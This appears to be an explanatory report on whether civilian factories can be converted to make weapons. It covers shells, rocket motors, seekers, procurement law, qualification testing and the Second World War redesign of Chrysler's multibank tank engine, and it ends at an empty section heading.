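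A cheap drone can replace a missile when the target is slow enough. Just Security compares Ukraine's Sting interceptor, which costs about $2,500, with an American Patriot missile at more than $3 million. Both can shoot down a propeller-driven attack drone. But the Patriot can also stop a ballistic missile, which flies far too fast for a Sting.

### Russia's Geran drones

The attack drones Ukraine most often has to intercept are Russian Gerans. The Geran-2 is Russia's version of the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that carries tens of kilograms of explosive for hundreds of kilometres. It is much bigger than an FPV drone and has a petrol engine. Zarubin puts the cost of a Shahed at $30,000 to $50,000, about a hundred times the price of his own drone.

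Russia makes Geran long-range attack drones in a purpose-built factory in the Alabuga special economic zone, an industrial park in Tatarstan. The airframes need large moulds and room to join wings to bodies, and each drone needs an engine and a substantial warhead. This work is easier to organise in one big plant than in dozens of rented rooms, though Ukraine's production of long-range attack drones shows that a single plant isn't strictly necessary. Concentrating production in Alabuga was less risky than it would be in Kyiv because Alabuga is roughly 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

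Many of the components are civilian. Tollast reports that investigators have found cameras made by Foxeer, a Chinese brand that also appears in the Ukrainian volunteers' list, on Geran-2 drones. The Snake Island Institute cites records of at least $67 million of Chinese exports to sanctioned Russian drone producers in 2023 and 2024. About $14.5 million of this went to companies connected with Shahed production at Alabuga. Ninety-seven suppliers sent aircraft engines, microchips, camera lenses, carbon fibre and fibreglass.

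Those sums probably cover only part of the trade. At Zarubin's prices, $14.5 million would buy 300 to 500 complete drones, and Russia has launched many thousands. Exporters also falsely describe some shipments, such as Chinese engines for attack drones that they declared as cooling units.

Russia therefore built new production facilities for the large, specialised part of the work and bought standard parts from civilian suppliers. It has used a similar mixture for smaller drones. According to the Snake Island Institute, Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the Ukrainian company TAF Drones, wanted to buy the whole output of the factory making 100,000 motors a month, but Russians bought the factory before he could complete the deal.

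Another Russian customer bought production lines from one of Vyriy's Chinese motor suppliers, intending to move the lines to Russia. This eventually helped Ukraine too. Once the Russian company could make its own motors, the supplier told Babenko that he could order with almost no wait.

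## Weapon parts that civilian factories cannot make

A country can convert any number of car plants and still run short of the weapon parts they cannot make. Ukrainian volunteers could buy every part of an FPV drone from a hobby shop except the warhead, and bigger weapons have more parts that civilian suppliers don't make. A shell needs explosive to fill it and a propellant charge to fire it from the gun. A missile usually needs a rocket motor and a seeker, the sensor in its nose that finds the target.

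### New plants for munitions in the Second World War

Commercial factories "could not easily be converted" to making propellant and explosives, according to CSBA's history of the American munitions programme. In July 1940 the country's whole munitions industry could make only 30 tons a day of smokeless powder, the propellant for guns, and 12 tons of TNT. The army therefore spent about $3 billion by the end of 1942 on more than 60 government-owned, contractor-operated munitions plants, and the navy built ten more. A single plant in West Virginia later averaged 125 tons of TNT a day at its peak.

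Construction was fairly quick. A shell-loading plant took nine months to build on average, while Britain had never built an ordnance plant in less than a year. The army also started early, with 22 plants under construction by the end of 1940. Until Pearl Harbor, critics complained that it was building powder and loading plants before it had made full use of the old ones. *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back On Its Feet* (Hacker, 2025) reports that many items still took two to three years to reach full production, compared with the 18 months planners had expected.

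As in the tank and aircraft programmes, managers switched to munitions more easily than factories did. Quaker Oats, Procter & Gamble and the paint company Sherwin-Williams all ran bomb- or shell-loading plants, but nobody tried to fill shells in a cereal factory. The army chose such firms for their management and finances, and most had never made munitions.

### A 155 mm shell

The body of a 155 mm shell starts as a block of steel. Workers heat the block to nearly 1,000°C, then presses pierce it and stretch it into a hollow cylinder. Another press narrows the nose, heat treatment hardens the steel, and lathes cut the body to its final size. Civilian forges that make axles or gas cylinders have similar furnaces and presses, and heavy machine shops have suitable lathes, so the body is the easiest part of the shell for a converted factory to make. Rheinmetall's Berlin plant suggests that a car-parts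 factory can also make shell bodies, though probably only with heavier machines than it already had.

However, this step has gone badly wrong at a new factory in Mesquite, Texas. In 2022 the US Army hired General Dynamics to set up the factory with an immediately available Turkish production line. The line used flow-forming, in which a fast-spinning machine squeezes the steel into shape. ProPublica found that the Turkish company had designed the line for an older shell made of a different steel. The current shell flies about 6 kilometres farther, according to IMPO's *Ammo Factory Fails to Produce Any Shells After $469M Army Investment*. The Army says the project has cost $533 million, and the factory has not made one usable shell body.

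So a line designed for a very similar product failed, and a civilian forge would need more adapting. But the line's process was also unproven, and a Pennsylvania plant run by the same company met its target. The table shows monthly shell body output from an inspector general's review, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

| Plant | Planned | March 2026 |
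|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |

The army puts its output at 36,000 shells a month, up from about 14,000 in 2022 but far below its goal of 100,000 by October 2025. The two Pennsylvania plants account for all 36,000, so the total may leave out the Canadian one. According to Task & Purpose, Ukraine was at one stage firing about 8,000 of these shells a day, which would use up a month's output in less than five days. The army now hopes to get 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from new sources it expects to have by December 2028.

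At the filling plant, workers melt the explosive, pour it into the shell body and control how it cools, because a crack or bubble could make the shell explode in the gun. They then inspect the filling, usually by X-ray. Food and paint factories have heated kettles and pouring lines, but they are too close to other buildings and the public. Makers of mining explosives are the nearest civilian equivalent, since they already have isolated sites and trained staff.

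An owner with a suitable site can add shell-filling capacity cheaply. The U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility* describes a plant in Parsons, Kansas, that will fill 12,000 shells a month after a $36 million army investment. That is $3,000 for each shell of monthly capacity, compared with almost $18,000 at Mesquite if that plant had worked as planned. The Parsons figure may leave out the operator's own spending.

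The propellant charge goes into the gun behind the shell. Its main ingredient is usually nitrocellulose, which chemical plants make by treating cotton or wood fibre with strong acids. Civilian plants already make a milder grade for lacquers and inks, but they generally lack the equipment to turn the military grade into propellant grains and the isolated buildings to dry them in. Most plants that have both make powder for rifle cartridges, so they are already part of the munitions industry.

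The step that limits output has changed over time. Around the time Mesquite opened, Major General John Reim, who runs the army's ammunition programmes, told Janes that metal parts had been the limit at first but explosive and propellant had become the concern. He was presumably counting on Mesquite to supply the metal parts. In July 2026 the inspector general said metal parts were again the limit (Army Times, 2026).

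The filling plants have spare capacity. Janes puts the Iowa plant's capacity at 30,000 shells a month, and Shephard Media's *US and Europe continue moves to boost 155mm munitions production* gives 50,000 for a new plant in Arkansas once it is fully running. Parsons would bring the total to 92,000. Converted forges and machine shops could therefore add a lot of American shells before filling became the limit, provided there was enough explosive and propellant.

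### A solid rocket motor

The war with Iran has made rocket motors more urgent, because every interceptor fired needs a replacement with a new motor. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that the US stock of Patriot interceptors fell from 2,330 before the war to between 759 and 827 by August 2026. The US stock of THAAD interceptors, which destroy ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, fell from 452 to between 234 and 278. President Trump disputes that there is a shortage, but his deputy defence secretary gave manufacturers 21 days to submit plans for faster production, according to Fortune's *Pentagon tells defense execs to submit plans in 3 weeks* (2026).

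A solid rocket motor is a tube packed with rubbery propellant, with a nozzle at one end. To make the propellant, workers mix an oxidiser and a metal powder into a liquid binder. Sealant and dough factories use broadly similar mixers, but friction or a spark can ignite rocket propellant, so operators usually run propellant mixers remotely from another building. In October 2025 an explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems, a Tennessee supplier of explosives to several motor makers, killed 16 people and levelled a building. The explosion began where workers mixed and heated the explosives. NASASpaceflight (2025) reports that the motor maker Northrop Grumman is adding 11 buildings for mixing and casting at one site in Utah.

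The ingredients are also hard to get. The usual oxidiser is ammonium perchlorate, a toxic chemical with only one American producer, American Pacific. Solid propellant has had few commercial uses since the Space Shuttle stopped flying (The Washington Times, 2025), so there is no large civilian perchlorate industry to convert. American Pacific is spending $100 million to raise capacity at its Utah site by 50 per cent.

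Helicon, a small Florida company that wants to become the second supplier of a common propellant binder, expects to need 18 months to two years after it gets funding, according to Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch* (2026). Even an ordinary ingredient is hard to replace. Andy Davis of the Norwegian motor maker Nammo said that switching to another firm's aluminium powder can mean testing the propellant again for approval, and perhaps the motor and the missile too.

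Workers then pour the mixture into the motor case and heat it until it sets to the consistency of a pencil eraser (L3Harris, *How Solid Rocket Motors Work*, 2024). Many factories have large ovens, but few have them at a safe distance from everything else. Curing commonly takes days, and each motor takes up space the whole time. If the cure takes five days, a building with room for 100 motors can finish only 20 a day, however fast the mixers work.

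Mobility Engineering's *Rocket Factory In-A-Box Missile Propulsion Anytime, Anywhere* describes a programme that aims to mix propellant ingredients up to 20 times faster with sound vibrations, and to print propellant that cures as the printer lays it down. These are the programme's own claims. Printing could matter more than faster mixing, which would save little time if curing still took days. The programme would still need a site that can handle explosives.

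Manufacturers inspect finished motors, usually with X-rays, because a crack exposes more propellant to the flame, which can raise the pressure enough to burst the case. Civilian laboratories also X-ray welds and castings, but most cannot accept a motor loaded with propellant. Manufacturers also test-fire samples. ASDNews' *L3Harris Scales Up Rocket Motor Testing at Camden Site* (2025) reports that one site in Arkansas test-fires more than 6,000 motors a year.

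The empty case and the nozzle are much better candidates for conversion. Anduril, a defence start-up, noticed that one of its nozzle suppliers had machines that could wind composite material into large shapes. Its engineers taught the supplier to make motor cases, and Anduril has since fired motors that use them. L3Harris paid for new tooling at another case supplier, which then increased its monthly output elevenfold. Some nozzles take seven to ten months to arrive, so more suppliers would help.

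Chris Kubasik, the head of L3Harris, argues that the industry needs more makers of nozzles, igniters and cases rather than more motor companies, which would have to wait for parts from the same suppliers. He has an obvious interest in discouraging competitors, but Govini, a defence software company, also found that the two main American motor makers depend on a handful of shared suppliers. *Solid Rocket Motors*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), includes an estimate that the number of suppliers fell from 5,000 to 1,000 over two decades.

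The Department of War (2026) announced $191 million of investment in rocket motor production. *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense*, a CSIS study by Rumbaugh and Karako, favours multi-year orders and direct investment in suppliers. Two motor makers that would benefit from both helped pay for the study. Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) argue in *How Chemistry and Rocket Motors Constrain American Warfighting* that funding alone cannot remove the limit on production. Their argument is supported by the fact that even a fully funded binder plant would take up to two years to build.

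### A missile seeker

A seeker detects heat, light or radar reflections from a target and guides the missile toward it. The detector is hard for civilian factories to make. Many heat-seeking missiles use detectors that are made from unusual semiconductors and work best when very cold. An ordinary chip plant processes silicon and would need different equipment and materials to make them. Civilian thermal cameras mostly use uncooled detectors, which are cheaper but less sensitive. Contract manufacturers could assemble many of the seeker's circuit boards if they could get the chips.

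Technicians then fit the detector, lenses and moving mount together, and small errors in alignment can make the missile miss. Camera and medical-device factories have workers with similar skills. But *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) shows how hard it can be to restart production of even an established design. When the United States ordered new Stinger anti-aircraft missiles in May 2022, it had not bought any for itself in 18 years. Some seeker parts were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them. Workers assemble the missile by hand, and most who knew how had retired. The manufacturer first expected to resume production in 2023, but later expected deliveries no earlier than mid-2026.

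Testing is probably the hardest step for a civilian plant to take over. The factory has to check that the seeker follows a moving target and ignores distractions, often using a simulated target and a table that imitates the missile's movements. Loidolt notes that specialised test equipment takes a long time to build and is expensive to keep ready while production is stopped.

Technical difficulty only partly explains which missiles were slow to arrive. Between 2022 and 2024, production of the Patriot's PAC-3 MSE interceptor doubled, while production of the simpler Javelin anti-tank missile rose by only 14 per cent. Loidolt attributes the difference mainly to pre-war orders that had kept the Patriot's suppliers busy. He compared only four weapons, but the Stinger's history fits his explanation. A civilian plant new to seekers would start without suppliers, trained staff or test equipment.

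### The scarcest part sets the output

Denain and Rivière's calculation for robot parts also works for weapons. If Sᵢ is the monthly supply of part i and nᵢ is the number of that part in each weapon, then

finished weapons per month = the smallest of S₁/n₁, S₂/n₂, S₃/n₃ and so on

Suppose a converted car plant makes 10,000 missile airframes a month, but only 500 motors arrive and each missile needs one. The plant can finish 500 missiles a month, and the other 9,500 airframes go into storage. Output would rise only if more motors arrived. The figure of 500 is realistic, since Anduril's new plant in Mississippi aims to reach 6,000 small motors a year, or 500 a month, by the end of 2026.

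If a missile factory receives 500 motors and 700 seekers a month, doubling the motors raises output only to 700, because seekers become the limit. If inspection rejects a tenth of the 500 motors, the factory can make only 450 missiles. With enough seekers and 2,000 motors in storage in addition to the monthly 500, it could make 1,000 missiles a month for four months before falling back to 500.

Different weapons also rely on the same limited supplies of parts and materials. Perchlorate used in one missile's motor is not available for another's, so adding up the capacity of every motor plant can overstate what they could make together.

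### Substitutes and what they lose

Mining companies use ammonium nitrate explosives in far greater quantities than armies use TNT. In both world wars, armies made scarce TNT go further by mixing it with ammonium nitrate, which is also a fertiliser. But the usual mining explosives release less energy than TNT for a given volume and shatter steel less effectively. Many spoil in damp storage, and they may not withstand the shock of being fired from a gun. They are more plausible in a large bomb or attack drone than in a shell, but the warhead must still be bigger to have the same effect, which reduces range somewhat.

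Piston and small jet engines avoid the rocket motor's chemistry. They take oxygen from the air, so they can often carry a weapon farther on the same weight of fuel. Their main drawback is that they are slower. A propeller drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour needs almost three hours to cover 500 kilometres, while a jet at 800 kilometres an hour needs about 38 minutes and a ballistic missile needs only a few. A slower weapon gives defenders more time to shoot it down, and its target may have moved by the time it arrives.

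Civilian factories make small piston engines in large numbers for tools and vehicles, but an aircraft needs a light one that can run at high power for hours. Small jet engines have a much smaller civilian market, mainly for model aircraft, so they could become the scarcest part.

The Pentagon is already ordering low-cost cruise missiles, which usually have a small jet engine. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* describes a request for over 27,000 air-launched missiles over five years, or about 450 a month, and some 10,000 ground-launched missiles by early 2030. Air-launched missiles get their initial speed from the aircraft, but ground-launched ones often need a small rocket booster, so they reduce the demand for propellant without ending it.

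Commercial cameras can replace some seekers. A phone-type camera with suitable software can guide a weapon to a building or vehicle in clear daylight, and it sends out no signal for an enemy to jam. It works much less well at night and in fog or smoke. A thermal camera helps in the dark but costs more. A radar seeker can usually find an aircraft at much longer range than either camera, and through cloud. Supply can also become a problem later because manufacturers replace commercial electronics much faster than armies replace missiles. Loidolt names these short product lives as a common reason missile parts go out of production.

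The camera's short range matters much more when the target is fast. If the camera can pick out a target 2 kilometres away, an interceptor closing on a slow drone at 100 metres a second has 20 seconds to correct its course. Against a ballistic missile, the closing speed may be 2,000 metres a second or more, which leaves at most one second. A piston or small jet engine also could not get an interceptor to such a missile in time, so Patriot and THAAD interceptors still need specialised motors and seekers.

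## Orders, legal powers and weapons testing

A car-parts firm that could make missile fins may still decide not to, because the government could stop ordering after a year and the machines the firm bought for the work might be of little use. If the firm does take the order, the military has to test the fins before trusting them on a missile. These obstacles can keep a capable factory out of arms production for years.

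### Why firms wait

Suppose, with invented figures, that the firm must spend $12 million on machines and would earn $3 million a year from the fins. If the orders stopped, it might resell the machines for about $3.4 million, at the Californian aerospace sales' average of 28 cents on the dollar. To break even, it would have to earn the other $8.6 million from the fins before then, which would take almost three years.

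If the fins replaced a car part that earns $2 million a year, switching would add only $1 million a year to the firm's profits, so recovering the $8.6 million would take almost nine years. Detroit's carmakers faced much the same choice in 1941, but not when they made ventilators in 2020.

Today's big arms companies are also reluctant to add capacity in peacetime. Wanek notes that many policymakers blame a lack of competition and the companies' focus on shareholder returns.

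### Longer orders, paid tooling and trial runs

A longer order gives a firm more time to recover its costs. Congress normally funds missiles one year at a time, but it can authorise multi-year contracts, which usually cover up to five years and entitle the manufacturer to compensation if the government cancels. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, a summary of the final spending bill, lists this authority for eight types of missile, including the Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor and the Tomahawk cruise missile. In the example, five years would be long enough for a firm with idle capacity but too short for one that had to stop making the car part.

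Orders are still uncertain. The 2026 bill largely left out a last-minute request for $28 billion of munitions (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Pentagon has also signed framework agreements with arms companies before Congress has approved the money (Sun, 2026, *Pentagon asks manufacturers for plans to boost weapons production*). These agreements signal an intention to buy, so a supplier that orders machines because of one takes the risk that Congress will not fund the purchase.

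If the government pays for the machines, the firm in the example comes out ahead in the first year, even if it gives up the car part. The Pentagon can make such payments under Title III of the 1950 Defense Production Act. I-Connect007 reports 21 such investments in the 2025 financial year, worth $939.7 million. One recent round put $120 million into eight rocket-motor projects, including $27.7 million for a maker of the insulation that lines motor cases. The 2026 bill added $500 million for the rocket-motor industry, partly to qualify smaller suppliers.

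Governments can also place small trial orders in peacetime. Under a 1938 law, the US military gave manufacturers "educational orders" for equipment they might have to make in a war. Each firm had to review the design, suggest changes to make mass production easier, and obtain what it needed to prove its methods. Wanek reports that Winchester expected to start full production of the M1 rifle a year sooner because of its order. Winchester already made guns, so a firm new to weapons might have gained more from the practice, or might have found one small order too little to learn from.

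Wanek suggests reviving the trial orders of the 1930s through "other transaction" agreements, which let the Pentagon pay for prototypes without following most of its purchasing rules. A firm might, for example, make a few hundred spare parts for Ukrainian equipment. Trial orders reveal missing tools and unclear drawings early, but they add little capacity. In the 1930s, the government still had to supply some of the tooling.

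### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Title I of the Act lets the government put a priority rating on an order. The supplier must fill it ahead of unrated civilian work, and must put the same rating on the orders it places for parts and materials. The Pentagon issues hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year. If the fin maker's new mills are waiting behind a car company's order, a rating can move them up the queue. The rating doesn't increase the machine builder's capacity, so other customers get their mills later.

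Priority ratings are much less useful for forcing a conversion. Under the Act's regulations, a firm may reject a rated order for something it does not normally supply, so a maker of car doors could turn down an order for missile fins. The Act also lets the president allocate materials and facilities, which is closer to the wartime curtailment of car production. Using that power widely would take steel or factory time from civilian customers, which would be hard to justify politically without a major war.

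General Motors' ventilator contract of April 2020 was a rated order, but the company had announced its project with Ventec more than two weeks earlier. So the rating probably did more to help GM get parts than to persuade it to make ventilators.

In June 2026, President Trump used a different part of the Act to let munitions makers work with each other and the Pentagon on supply and production problems through voluntary agreements (Edwards, 2026, *Michael Cadenazzi*). The Act gives them some protection from competition law, which competitors could break by discussing these matters privately. The arrangement resembles the sharing of methods that Detroit manufacturers accepted after Pearl Harbor, but it does not oblige anyone to produce anything.

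### The Pentagon's talks with car makers

In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that senior defence officials had held talks with General Motors, Ford, GE Aerospace and the truck maker Oshkosh. The talks, which began before the war with Iran, were "preliminary and wide-ranging", according to Reuters' *Pentagon approaches automakers, manufacturers to boost weapons production, WSJ reports* (2026). Officials said the companies might have to back up the usual arms makers, and asked whether they could switch quickly to defence work. Reuters could not verify the report.

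The Miami Herald's *Defense officials ask GM, Ford for military manufacturing bump* (2026) adds that General Motors chief executive Mary Barra and Ford chief executive Jim Farley took part. General Motors said it does not comment on speculation, and Ford declined to comment.

The officials also asked about barriers, and those discussed included contracting requirements and the bidding process, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration taps automakers to boost weapons production in WWII-style push* (2026). These are obstacles for a firm that has never sold to the military, but General Motors already has a defence subsidiary that makes light army vehicles. For a company of its size, the lack of a large, reliable order is probably the bigger problem.

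None of the four companies appears to have announced a weapons contract resulting from the talks. Even if one does, the contract may be weak evidence of conversion. Oshkosh has long built military trucks and GE Aerospace makes engines for fighter aircraft, so both could take on more military work without converting a civilian factory.

In July, the Department of War (2026) suspended the second phase of a cybersecurity scheme, which would have required many suppliers to get certification from an outside assessor. The suspension saves new suppliers time and money, but makes weapon designs more likely to end up on poorly protected computers.

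Arms manufacturers' answers to the Pentagon's 21-day request for faster production were still private in late September (Oliverio, 2026, *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons*). A Pentagon spokesman said the answers would inform the 2028 budget, so any money that depends on that budget will not arrive before October 2027.

### The Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network

The most ambitious American attempt to arrange conversion in advance is the Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network. Nathan Diller, chief executive of Divergent, which 3D-prints metal structures for cars and weapons, proposed it to lawmakers in January 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers urge Pentagon to establish dual-use factories aimed at scaling weapons development*, he modelled it on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise aircraft for emergencies and in return can bid for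 peacetime military business.

The original proposal closely matched what Divergent sells. The House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-162* recommended about $131.7 million to start a network of AI-driven factories that would print metal parts. The factories would make commercial goods in peacetime and structures for missiles, ships or vehicles in wartime, using "the same tooling on the same day". The committee expected that changing products would require no capital spending, and asked for a plan to qualify the first factory in the 2026 financial year.

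A metal printer can switch from making car brackets to making missile brackets by loading a new file. But for large quantities, printing is usually slower and more expensive per part than stamping or casting, and printed parts often need heat treatment and machining afterwards. The printer also cannot make the explosive, propellant or seeker.

Wanek wrote his study while the network was still a proposal, and he imagines a wider range of members. He lists four ways to use them:

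- Firms with suitable factories could make simple items in large numbers under their own contracts, such as wheeled vehicles, commercial drones and small-calibre ammunition.
- Subcontractors could make scarce parts for the established producers of missiles, ships and aircraft.
- Technology companies could help improve old equipment and develop new weapons in response to problems on the battlefield.
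- Contract manufacturers could adapt designs for mass production and then build them.

Ammunition is an odd choice for the list of simple items, because every cartridge contains propellant. Subcontracting looks like the easiest way to start, since the established arms company already knows the tests and remains responsible for the whole weapon. The navy has used new suppliers this way to ease shortages of rocket motors and electronic parts.

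Wanek considers $131 million too little to have a meaningful long-term effect on production capacity. Members would need audits, conversion plans, incentives and probably some tooling. He does not estimate the right amount and calls for more research on it. The $131 million is about a quarter of what the army says it has spent on the Mesquite shell factory.

Congress set up the network in the defence authorisation law of December 2025. Schadlow and Dressler write in *New Initiatives at the DoW's Office of Industrial Base Growth* that the law authorised $131 million for a pilot. The money itself has to come from a separate appropriation law, and the final 2026 spending bill contained $177.4 million. That is about a third more than the original proposal, though still small for a national network.

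The network now extends beyond printing factories. Any commercial manufacturer can volunteer to shift part of its capacity to military goods in an emergency, and the Pentagon must compile a national register of what American factories can make. Before the Second World War, the War Department similarly surveyed about 25,000 plants and chose about 10,000 for war production.

Schadlow and Dressler interviewed Russell Winter, a toolmaker who runs a business matching small machine shops with contracts. He estimates that small shops use only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity, compared with about 80 per cent at larger firms. If he is right, a shop at 25 per cent could triple its output without buying a machine, but it would have to find the machinists. Winter also has a commercial interest in promoting spare capacity.

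So far, firms can register their interest online, according to the Department of War's *Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network (CRMN)*. A registered firm still needs a conversion plan, tooling and approved parts. The network was still looking for manufacturers a week after the 2026 financial year ended on 30 September, judging by the headline of *Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network Wants You; Where the Robots Reside* (Scimeca, De Lombaerde and colleagues, 2026).

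### From first article to live firing

Qualification starts with the first article, an early sample made with the tools and methods the factory will use in production. Inspectors compare it with the drawing and check the records for its material and heat treatment. Engineers then test parts, assemblies and finally the complete weapon. The table shows the main steps for a missile and how far simulation can help.

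| Step | What it checks | What simulation can do |
|---|---|---|
| First-article inspection | Dimensions, materials and workmanship | Very little, since the question is what the factory actually made |
| Strength and vibration | Survival in transport, launch and flight | Find weak points and reduce the number of samples |
| Climate and ageing | Effects of heat, cold, damp and storage | Predict temperatures, but not reliably how new materials age |
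| Guidance | Whether the missile finds and follows its target | Replace many flights by feeding a false target to a real seeker |
| Safety | Response to fire, bullets and drops | Help choose the tests |
| Motor firing | Thrust and pressure in hot and cold conditions | Predict normal burning, but miss unknown defects |
| Live firing | Whether everything works together | Cover conditions between those of the real flights |

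A new supplier of an existing part doesn't always have to repeat every test. A fin cut from the same alloy to the same drawing may need only inspection and strength tests, but a new propellant needs most of those tests, including ageing tests in which engineers keep samples warm for weeks or months.

The tests are often short, but making the samples, waiting for a suitable test range and correcting any failures can take far longer. In one traditional safety test, engineers heat a munition by 3.3°C an hour until it reacts, so going from 50°C to 150°C takes about 30 hours.

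The US Army's Precision Strike Missile, a ground-launched ballistic missile, first flew in December 2019. It completed its production qualification flights in November 2023, and the first deliveries followed a month later. The army formally approved it for production in July 2025, more than five and a half years after the first flight. Those years included developing the missile, so a second factory making the same missile should need less time.

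The Pentagon publicly showed LUCAS, an American attack drone based on the Shahed-136, in July 2025 and had a squadron in the Middle East by early December, less than five months later. That period leaves out earlier design and testing, but even if that work took a year or two, LUCAS reached the field much faster than the missile.

One reason is that test flights of a cheap drone cost so little. Suppose the military wants to be confident, to a level C, that a weapon works at least a fraction R of the time. If every test succeeds, the number of tests it needs is

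n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Demonstrating 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence takes 22 firings without a failure. Patriot interceptors cost more than $3 million each, so 22 firings would use up over $66 million of missiles. The same number of BlueBird's $360 FPV drones would cost about $8,000. Militaries therefore test-fire only a few expensive missiles and rely on ground tests and simulations for much of their evidence. Those simulations are trustworthy only where their predictions have already matched the results of real firings.

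Czinger (2026), in *Building an Arsenal That Survives the Tenth Salvo*, wants certification to be attached to the design file, so that a second factory would not have to start the process again. He puts current lead times for munitions at two to four years. He founded Divergent and declares his commercial interest. His idea is plausible for printed metal parts if each factory has the same type of machine and records every build, though inspectors would still need to check samples from each site. It would work badly for propellant, because small differences in ingredients or mixing can change how a motor burns.

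### How Ukraine shortened approval

Ukraine's wartime rules let the armed forces use new equipment after a simplified check of its documents and performance, without the full state trials that formal adoption requires. Officials say approval can now take weeks, compared with a year or more before the invasion. Much of the remaining testing happens in combat, and manufacturers use soldiers' reports to correct the next batch.

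Shorter trials save months, but pilots discover faults that longer ones might have caught. A drone that fails in the air wastes a mission and may leave its crew exposed while they prepare another. Approving about six new models of equipment a day also leaves units with many kinds of batteries, radios and spare parts to manage.

The risk is greater with ammunition, because a faulty round can explode in the barrel and kill the crew, whereas a faulty FPV drone usually fails at some distance from its pilot. In late 2024 Ukraine withdrew tens of thousands of domestically made 120-millimetre mortar rounds after soldiers complained that many had failed to explode. The round was an established type, so the fault lay in production and batch inspection rather than in hasty approval of a new design.

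## Redesigning weapons to fit existing factories

A factory can have firm orders and money for tests but still lack the machines to make a weapon as designed. The army can then wait for new machines, or engineers can change the design. The handbag-frame maker of 1942 changed the design by replacing a milled casting with pressed steel. Two car companies did the same on a much larger scale with a tank engine and a submachine gun. Both products went into mass production, so the benefits and drawbacks of redesigning them are easier to trace.

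### How design for producibility works

Design for producibility means choosing a product's shape, materials and parts so that available factories can make it quickly. Weapons engineers usually start from what the weapon must do and then look for machines that can make it. Here they work in roughly this order:

1. List the machines, skills and parts that are available, and how much each could supply in a month.
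2. Set the lowest performance the army would accept.
3. Choose shapes and components that fit the list.
4. Remove the scarcest parts.
5. Build samples and test them.
6. Revise the design and repeat.

The second step depends on the buyer. If the army insists that the new weapon do everything the existing one can, the engineers will probably end up with the same parts. For the gun that became the M3, the army wanted 90 per cent of shots to hit a target six feet square at 50 yards. This undemanding standard allowed the engineers to use a cheap barrel and a stamped body.

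The fourth step can raise output without new machines. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missile has four fins, each turned by its own servo, a small geared motor. If suppliers deliver 2,000 servos a month, the factory can finish 500 missiles. If engineers give the missile wings and steer it with only two moving surfaces, the same servos are enough for 1,000.

The winged missile turns more slowly and takes up more room under an aircraft. Output also doubles only if there are enough of all the other parts, so the engineers have to go through the list again. The next shortage may be rocket motors, which they can replace only with a slower engine.

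### Five car engines in one tank

In 1941, a shortage of engines held back American tank production more than anything else. The standard medium tank used an air-cooled engine that aircraft makers also needed. Between April and July, planned tank output rose from 1,000 to 2,000 a month, according to Tank Archives' *A Tank for Allies* (2019). The army asked Chrysler for a tank engine that the company could put into production on existing machine tools. History of War's *Medium Tank M3A4* dates the request to June 1941.

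Chrysler had a six-cylinder car engine that was far too weak for a tank, so its engineers bolted five of them around one large cast-iron crankcase. Each engine kept its own crankshaft, with a gear on the end, and the five gears turned a central gear that drove the tank. The combined engine, the A57 multibank, had 30 cylinders and produced 370 horsepower in normal running.

*Chrysler A57 Multibank Tank Engine* (Pearce, 2012) reports that the multibank's cylinder blocks, cylinder heads, pistons, connecting rods and crankshafts were the same as in the car engine. Chrysler could therefore make them with tooling it already had. It needed new designs mainly for the crankcase, the gears and the cooling system. The end of car production in early 1942 also freed the old engine lines just before Chrysler needed them for the multibank.

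Chrysler had a test engine running in a tank by mid-November 1941 and began production in April 1942, ten months after the army's request. Packard and Ford had taken about a year to deliver their first aircraft engines, even though they were working from finished designs. By September 1943 Chrysler had built 9,965 multibanks, or about 550 a month, using nearly 50,000 sets of car-engine parts.

The engine weighed about 2.4 tonnes with its radiator, fan and clutch, and it did not fit the tank. According to History of War's *Medium Tank M4A4/ Sherman V*, Chrysler lengthened the engine compartment by 11 inches, added bulges to the floor and rear deck, and moved the wheels further apart to keep the tank balanced.

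Early multibanks had many faults, partly because Chrysler was using car parts in ways their designers had not intended. The cylinder blocks were meant to stand upright, but four of the five now leaned over, so engineers had to redrill the water passages. Each block had its own water pump. The pumps' drive belts often broke, and mechanics had to lift out the whole engine to replace a belt. Chrysler later fitted a single gear-driven pump and moved the carburettors to the top, where crews could reach them.

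With these changes the engine became reliable. *The Chrysler A57 Page*, an enthusiast's account from The Sherman Tank, gives an average of 240 hours before a serious failure, compared with 218 for the aircraft engine and 255 for Ford's tank engine. British figures give 4,000 kilometres between overhauls for the multibank tank and 3,200 for a diesel version.

Soviet testers disagreed, concluding in a report included in Tank Archives' *Lend Lease Impressions* (2013) that the engine made the tank less reliable and harder to service. However, the only engine problem mentioned in Tank Archives' longer account of the trials is with the oil filter, over 1,850 kilometres. The testers may have been judging the engine's complexity rather than its performance.

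Their complaint about fuel is better supported. On dirt roads, the tank burned 509 litres per 100 kilometres, about twice as much as the diesel version. They also thought the engine made the tank more expensive, which is plausible because the engine had five crankshafts. The redesign probably saved time and machine tools rather than money.

Before Chrysler had finished improving the engine, the US Army decided not to use the tank in combat. It used some for training, and Britain eventually received 7,167 of the 7,499 M4A4s, the main type with this engine. Chrysler sent technicians to teach British mechanics how to keep them running.

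### A submachine gun from a headlamp factory

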